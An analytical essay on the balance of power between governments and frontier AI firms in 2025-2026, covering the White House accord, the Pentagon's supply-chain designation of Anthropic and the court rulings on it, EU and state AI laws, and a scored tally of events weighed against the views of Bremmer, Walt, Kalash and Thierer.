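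Outsiders can't easily tell which models have gone through the process, because the tests are classified and the order doesn't require anyone to publish a list. Anthropic's Mythos is one of the better-documented cases of early access. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Anthropic announced its plan to deploy the model for cyber defense on 7 April, eight weeks before President Trump signed the order, so the framework can't have produced that access.

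Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was suspended for about 18 days in June. The June order also gave no agency the power to require this suspension. If an agency required it under some other law, the suspension would be strong evidence of state authority, because a government would have taken a frontier model away from its users. If Anthropic made the decision alone, it was exercising ordinary control over its own product. Until a document establishes who decided, it is safest to count the episode as evidence for neither side.

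### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company promised to set up:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
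- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers sends them to the government. Under the reporting duty that ended in January 2025, companies sent test results to the Commerce Department. The accord covers more of what happens inside a company than that duty did, but officials could learn less from it.

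Companies hire their own auditors under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Financial auditors also depend on their clients for fees, but they work to standards that their clients didn't write. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop the standards among themselves.

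Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of AI data centers, are not part of the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. A listed company would take a bigger risk by lying about compliance than by leaving the accord, since regulators can penalize it for misleading investors.

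A separate order that President Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. That deadline passed on 28 November. The order gives developers no new duties, but a definition could matter later if Congress used it in a statute, because it would determine which systems the statute covered.

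### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

At the time of the signing, President Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Members of such a body can use only the powers over companies that existing law already gives them or their agencies.

The administration's AI task force, which appears to be the same body, met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's statement on the dates they set:

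| What the companies will do | By when | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | They "agreed" to it |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | They "agreed" to it |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | They "committed" to it |
| Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | They "will aim" to |

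The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired on 31 December would start work with no agreed minimum to measure the controls against, unless the companies finish the standards early. Because the minimum standards are internal, they could also differ between companies, which would make the audits hard to compare.

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so the accord was still a set of promises. Companies could meet every deadline without changing how they train or release a model. Better evidence would be the auditors' names, what each could examine, and some of their findings. A release postponed because of an auditor's finding would be stronger evidence.

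### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The administration treated Anthropic very differently. US defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

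That fall the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

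The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it could not check whether the department was complying. It also had no technical means of enforcing its terms or switching off a model it had delivered.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

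Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and one of them requires challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as the legal site Lawfare explains. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

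| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate", the product |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
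| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the government | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which raised the possibility that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

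Judge Lin also struck down the two broadest measures, President Trump's government-wide ban and the defense secretary's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. She found that section 3252 did not authorize the order.

The Washington court applied a broader statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this 2018 law a risk can come from anyone, even without hostile intent. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could therefore build a future model that refuses military tasks. In the majority's view, the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority concluded that the designation followed from the failed contract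 talks and rejected the claim of retaliation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so any of them could face the same designation after a contract dispute. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would qualify if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills.

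The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers one likely here because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

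### What Anthropic lost

Agencies began to act within hours of President Trump's post. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from a service that supplies AI to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had also dropped Claude, and Homeland Security leaders had called for firewalls to block it. The Defense Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic is not among the eight companies with agreements to run AI on the department's classified networks.

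Judge Lin's injunction allows civilian agencies to use Claude again but doesn't require them to. The Defense Department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer instructs them to in writing.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The figure comes from a lawsuit in which a large loss helped the company's case. The known contract was much smaller, worth at most $200 million, or about 0.2% of the $107.3 billion that investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. Anthropic may well have lost billions from customers who feared trouble with the government, but the designation didn't deter investors.

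The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after signing the designation, a senior defense official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos, according to news reports. Judge Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. The appeals court was not persuaded and described the continuing work as limited.

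The designation was an exercise of state authority because it restricted other companies' choices. A defense contractor that preferred Claude may now have to use something else for its government work. Ending the contract was not in itself an exercise of authority, since the Pentagon simply lost access to a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" and Anthropic lost a customer. The designation is much narrower than what Hegseth originally announced. If the courts had allowed him to bar military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, the order could have covered Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power and also sell to the military.

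Both statutes predate 2024. The government has gained power since then because it has become willing to use them against an American AI company and because one court read the 2018 law broadly.

### Laws that bind developers

European officials have stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

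California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers have to publish their safety plans, and all frontier developers have to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that can raise billions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. The federal government could sue to challenge these state laws under Executive Order 14365.

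The measures differ most in what happens when a company refuses:

| Measure | What officials want from the company | What they can do if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Early access to its strongest models | Nothing under the order |
| September 2026 accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Nothing under the accord |
| Pentagon designation | Acceptance of "all lawful uses" | Exclude its products from defense work |
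| California's Senate Bill 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and, for the strongest models, risk reduction | Fine it or withdraw the model from the EU market |

Only the EU law lets officials remove a model from general sale. By early December, the Commission had held that power for four months, and investigations of large companies usually take much longer. The law is in force, but its effect on the companies will remain uncertain until the Commission fines a developer or restricts a model.

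### Who gave way?

On one reading, events in 2026 showed that governments can discipline a leading AI developer without owning any of it. The administration used a few posts and a letter to remove Claude from much of the US government, and an appeals court approved the part that matters most to the military. Other developers now know what can happen if they refuse the Pentagon. In January, Hegseth had instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so a company that wants the work has to accept the clause or win an exception.

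However, deterrence is hard to measure. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns. If that is true, many of them would have accepted the clause without any threat.

The evidence for the opposing reading is what the government failed to get. Anthropic kept both restrictions. Hegseth threatened to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act but did not follow through. Doing so would have been a far greater use of state power than refusing to buy. For the other developers, review before release is voluntary and shorter than the administration first planned, and the companies hire their own auditors. Developers in the United States still decide whether to release their models.

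Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different decisions. The US government has considerable power over who sells AI to its military, and it used that power more aggressively in 2026 than before. It gained very little power over how companies train their models or when they release them to the public. A company that wants to keep its defense contracts may change its models to do so, but one that can do without the Pentagon's business, as Anthropic has so far, can still refuse to.

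## Combining the events into a net direction

The events of 2025 and 2026 point in different directions, so any overall verdict depends on how someone combines them. The table lists 23 events and marks the change each has made since the end of 2024: "Firms" for a change toward firms, "States" for a change toward states, and a dash for no clear change.

Some entries are judgment calls. The Diffusion Rule has one row because the Commerce Department issued and dropped it within the period, which left authority where it began. Anthropic's share sale appears under possession because money is one of the things frontier capability requires, although the company has had little time to spend it on computing power. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic counts in both directions because the military lost access to a model and used a legal power against its supplier.

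Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes how Washington shocked Europe in June by temporarily placing export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. The controls may explain the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 that month.

A new legal power counts as delivered only if officials have used it. Until then it is merely in force.

| Event | Possession | Access | Authority | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
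| Executive Order 14110 revoked (January 2025) | – | – | Firms | Delivered |
| Stargate (January 2025) | Firms | – | – | Delivered in part |
| Diffusion Rule issued and dropped (2025) | – | – | – | Never enforced |
| AI Action Plan, including model testing (July 2025) | – | States | – | Delivered in part |
| Intel stake (August 2025) | – | – | – | Delivered |
| JUPITER and Isambard-AI open in Europe (2025) | States | – | – | Delivered |
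| Energy Department's AI machines (October 2025) | – | States | – | Announced |
| Chip exports approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain (November 2025) | States | – | – | In force |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | – | States | – | Funded in part |
| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | – | – | – | In force |
| H200 chip sales to China (2026) | – | – | – | Delivered |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (January 2026) | – | – | States | In force |
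| Pentagon breaks with Anthropic (March 2026) | – | Firms | States | Delivered |
| Eight companies' classified-network agreements (2026) | – | States | – | In force |
| Order on early access to models (June 2026) | – | States | – | In force |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models (June 2026) | – | – | States | Delivered, then lifted |
| Pentagon's $46 billion request (2026) | States | – | – | Announced |
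| EU powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | – | – | States | In force |
| White House accord (September 2026) | – | – | – | Announced |
| Export consortia designated (November 2026) | – | – | – | In force |
| Anthropic's share sale (November 2026) | Firms | – | – | Delivered |
| Chip rule on remote access (November 2026) | – | – | States | In force |
| Possible stakes in OpenAI and Nvidia (2026) | – | – | – | Talks or remarks only |

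### Three totals

Counting every event equally gives a net result of nine events toward states (12 − 3). Twelve events favor states, three favor firms and seven show no clear change. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic has effects in both directions, which cancel out.

If we count only events that were at least partly delivered, nine remain. Three favor firms (the revocation, Stargate and the share sale), and three favor states (model testing, the European supercomputers and the June export controls). Two show no clear change and one shows movement in both directions, so the result is a tie. The tie depends on counting the June controls, which were temporary. Excluding them for that reason gives firms a 3 to 2 lead.

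**Weighing by computing power or money.** OpenAI's Abilene site, the only part of Stargate in operation, has about a million H100-equivalents if all eight buildings are running, or about 750,000 if only the six Oracle has confirmed are running. JUPITER and Isambard-AI together have about 29,000. Firms therefore gained 25 to 34 times as much computing power as states from these events.

Including plans narrows the gap. If Stargate's seven listed sites reach their planned size with chips like Abilene's, they will have about 8 million H100-equivalents. The money the Pentagon has requested would buy about 1.5 million at Abilene's cost, and Solstice would add 230,000. The Saudi chips and the other public machines of known size bring the public total to about 1.9 million. Firms would still lead by roughly four to one, even with Solstice credited to the government and OpenAI's Ohio campus left out.

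The ratio of firms' money to governments' money depends on which government projects are counted. Abilene's estimated cost and Anthropic's proceeds total about $136 billion, while the Genesis awards and the cost of Isambard-AI total about $1.1 billion. Even if JUPITER added another $1 billion to the government total, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

Broader comparisons give smaller ratios. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 with $3.3 billion of US federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 33 to 1. Industriemagazin's *Amazon, Microsoft und Nvidia* compares an estimated $772 billion of investment by four technology companies in 2026 with $171 billion of public investment in Germany in 2025, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The German figure covers public investment of every kind, and the magazine cautions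 that the two definitions differ. All these ratios favor firms, but it is hard to interpret their size without knowing what each one counts.

Here are the results by column:

| Method | Possession | Access | Authority | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event equally | States 3, firms 2 | States 5, firms 1 | States 5, firms 1 | States 12, firms 3 |
| Delivered events only | Firms 2, states 1 | 1 each | States 2, firms 1 | 3 each |
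| By computing power delivered | Firms, 25–34 to 1 | No measure | No measure | Firms |

The methods disagree completely on the overall totals, but less on the individual columns. Authority leans toward states under both methods that can measure it, though by only one event when only delivered events are counted. States' lead in possession under equal counting is weak, because two of their three events are a budget request and an export approval. Access is the least certain column. States have gained considerable access on paper, but mostly through agreements that companies could decline to renew.

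### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from the equal count and changes one choice in each row.

| Choice | All events | Authority only |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to December 2026, whole world | States 12, firms 3 | States 5, firms 1 |
| Start in 2019 instead | States 12, firms 2 | States 5, firms 0 |
| End in December 2025 instead | States 5, firms 2 | Firms 1, states 0 |
| United States only | States 9, firms 3 | States 4, firms 1 |

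**Starting in 2019** means the revocation of President Biden's order no longer counts toward firms, because the order and its revocation both fall within the period and cancel out. A full count would also add events from 2019 to 2024, including the chip controls on China, which would move authority further toward states. But the earlier start strengthens the case that possession moved toward firms, because it includes the rise in the private share of AI supercomputing from about 40% to 80%.

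**The end date** affects the result for the authority column most. All five of the states' gains there took effect in 2026, although legislators had passed the Californian and European laws earlier. Someone writing in December 2025 could fairly have said that the only completed change in authority favored firms.

Such a verdict can quickly become outdated. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two AI races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and wrote that neither was "in any meaningful sense regulated". His paper is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed the order on early access. The export controls on Anthropic followed that month, and the EU's powers and the chip rule came before the end of November. Ferguson could still argue that these measures are too weak to count as meaningful regulation, but he could no longer cite a lack of measures.

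Counting only events in the United States removes the one delivered gain in possession by states, because JUPITER and Isambard-AI are both in Europe. Firms then lead by 3 to 2 among delivered events.

A world count also needs care with China, which has no row in the table. Segal finds "little question" that the Chinese Communist Party is in command of the relationship with technology firms, and traces its plan over the past decade to move civilian technology to the military faster. That is a high level of state authority, but the table records changes since 2024, so China would get a row only if its government had tightened or loosened its control since then.

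### Why the totals can mislead

Some events depend on one another. The tests in the Action Plan and the June order on early access both concern voluntary access to models before release. The Energy Department's machines and the Genesis Mission belong to one effort in government science. The Pentagon signed up other suppliers for its classified networks while it was shutting out Anthropic. Counting each pair as one event would reduce the table from 23 rows to 20 and change the score from 12–3 to 10–3.

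Splitting events has the opposite effect. Stargate is one row, but it covers seven listed sites and the Ohio campus. Giving each its own row would raise the firms' total from 3 to 10, even though no one had built anything more. Any count like this depends on how finely the events are split, so a lead of one or two means very little.

The events were also easy to find because they were famous. Of the four that people cite most often (the revocation, Stargate, the Diffusion Rule's rescission and the Action Plan), two count toward firms, one counts toward states, and one shows no clear change. A wider search put states ahead, mainly because governments act through public orders and laws, while a company that buys another 100,000 chips may mention it only in a line of its accounts. Four of the world's five largest AI data centers, all held by companies, are missing from the table.

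Private research is even harder to capture. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside companies, and that the law requires them to disclose very little of it. A laboratory could therefore make a large advance that doesn't appear in a count of events.

Bills in Congress cause the opposite problem, because they are easy to find and most fail. Fist and Khan describe the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that companies use only internally. Counting both bills would raise the states' total from 12 to 14, although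 neither appears to have become law.

A fairer sample would use criteria set in advance, such as including every data center above 100 megawatts and every final federal rule on advanced chips. The list would be less interesting, but nobody could choose the entries to suit a conclusion.

The hardest problem is that chips and the legal power to halt a release have no common unit. Counting all of Abilene, firms gained about 970,000 more H100-equivalents than states from the delivered events, while states gained authority from four more events than firms did. The two sides would balance if each authority event were worth 970,000 ÷ 4, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the capacity of Solstice. The net direction would favor states if each event were worth more than that, and firms if it were worth less. Nobody buys or sells the power to withdraw a model from the European market,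 so there is no market price to check this value against.

Adding up the events may be the wrong way to combine them, because a change in possession can also affect what authority covers. If a developer doubles its computing power, a government that can restrict its models has authority over a more capable company, even though the law hasn't changed. Possession also gives a company influence of its own. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), in the journal *International Organization*, calls this "infrastructural power", meaning private authority that comes from controlling AI's technical foundations. The authority column leaves out infrastructural power because it covers only legal powers.

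The same spending can count as evidence for both states and firms. Chatham House reports an estimated $53 billion in Pentagon contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Those contracts gave the military access to the companies' products and gave the companies revenue to build more.

### Four verdicts and what would count against them

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that a few technology companies have become powers alongside states. He called this the "technopolar moment" in 2021, according to a passage of his that The Living Library quotes. His favorite example is from Ukraine, where Elon Musk's Starlink satellites kept the country online after Russia invaded. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack, and the Pentagon couldn't change his mind.

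In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer extends the argument to AI. Only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced models, and he expects any rules for today's models to be outdated before they take effect. He relies on evidence from the possession column and infers from it who makes the decisions.

He has also changed his view since 2021. In this later essay he describes a technopolar United States and a state-controlled China, and worries less about companies replacing governments than about the two merging. His 2026 commentaries focus on the lack of rules. In GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), published in late August, he argues that the near-total absence of governance is becoming untenable and says he is increasingly convinced by calls for the US government to slow AI development. GZERO Media's *The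 world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) followed in September, and in November he discussed the subject with former White House adviser Ben Buchanan on his television program.

Evidence against Bremmer would be a government imposing a costly decision on a leading developer and keeping it in force. The June export controls may be some evidence of this, depending on how much they cost Anthropic and why they ended. A European order to withdraw a major model would be stronger evidence. In Bremmer's favor, Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against a 90-day review of new models and the final version was shorter, which is close to what he predicts. His newer claim about a merger of state and corporate power is harder to test, because gains by either side could fit it. Supporting it would require evidence that the same people were making decisions for both.

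Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in November 2021, concluding that "the smart money would be on states". Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his case. Walt argues that companies have privileges such as limited liability because governments grant them, and that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. He adds that states control the legitimate use of force and that people turn to them in an emergency.

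His case rests on the authority column, so a list of privately owned data centers doesn't weaken it. A company may own a million chips, but a government can rewrite the laws that govern them. The November chip rule closely matches his Huawei example, because it lets US officials decide whether some Chinese companies can even rent American chips abroad.

A company that openly defied a lawful order and suffered little for it would be evidence against Walt. Anthropic came close when it turned down the Pentagon's terms, but refusing a contract is legal, and Defense Secretary Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company. How much the refusal hurt Anthropic is disputed. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the company took market share from OpenAI in 2026 and suggests that its stance probably won it some customers. When a government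 repeatedly declines to use a power, as with the unenforced Diffusion Rule, that also counts a little against Walt, since he assumes that states will act when it matters.

Walt does not appear to have returned to the argument with Bremmer. His most recent major essay, discussed in Foreign Affairs' *America the Predatory Hegemon* (2026), is about how Washington extracts concessions from other countries. The essay is consistent with his confidence in state power but doesn't address AI companies.

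S. Yash Kalash claims in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (July 2026) that governments have begun to nationalize AI without seizing any company. He writes that nationalization usually begins with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and that "by that definition" it has already started. This appears to be his latest statement on the subject. His US examples are the Intel stake, the revenue share on chip exports and OpenAI's reported 5% offer. Abroad, he points to European AI factories, sovereign wealth in the Gulf and reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI.

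Kalash uses examples from every column of the table, but his American examples are all in rows that show no clear change. The Intel shares give the government little influence, the revenue share gives it no chips, and OpenAI has handed over nothing. His argument therefore depends mostly on how he defines nationalization. Under the UN statisticians' test of control, no leading American developer has been even partly nationalized.

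His recommendations make the problem worse, because the more closely a public stake follows them, the less it resembles nationalization. He wants any such stake to sit in a separate fund, with capped or suspended votes and no power over what a model produces. The Korea Times' *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* (2026), by contrast, criticizes such arrangements, arguing that a public benefit fund proposed by Anthropic to hold the company's shares would leave control with Anthropic and give the public no voice.

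Some of Kalash's lesser-known proposals would matter more than shares. He suggests that governments ask for access rights, and for a duty to keep critical public services running if a developer fails. Those terms would shift access toward states, and might shift authority too. The claim that nationalization has begun would look wrong if the government stayed a passive shareholder or sold its stakes, while firms kept adding computing power faster than states. A golden share in OpenAI, with a veto over major decisions, would support the claim.

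Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, wants governments to do far less than any of this. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 8 June 2026, appears to be his latest full statement. In it, he rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit sharing. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many companies try, whereas a government that owns part of the industry would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

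Thierer's immediate targets were Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own 50% of the large AI companies and reported preliminary talks between officials and developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about shares or profits. (A later report said Anthropic had held no such talks.) Thierer's argument concerns what governments should do, so the table can't refute it. But it depends on a factual link between two columns, because he holds that even soft nationalization would bring government control.

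Intel is the best test of that link so far. The government's stake is passive, which counts against Thierer. The reported pressure on Intel to accept the deal supports him, although the government did not yet own shares. Stronger evidence against him would be several years in which companies with government shareholders developed new products as quickly as their competitors, with no sign of officials choosing the technology. Intel's higher share price doesn't show this, because investors may expect more government help.

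Thierer and Kalash disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both treat small government stakes as a form of nationalization, fear political interference in what models produce, and would rather regulate through general laws. They disagree about whether a government can hold shares in a company without interfering in it.
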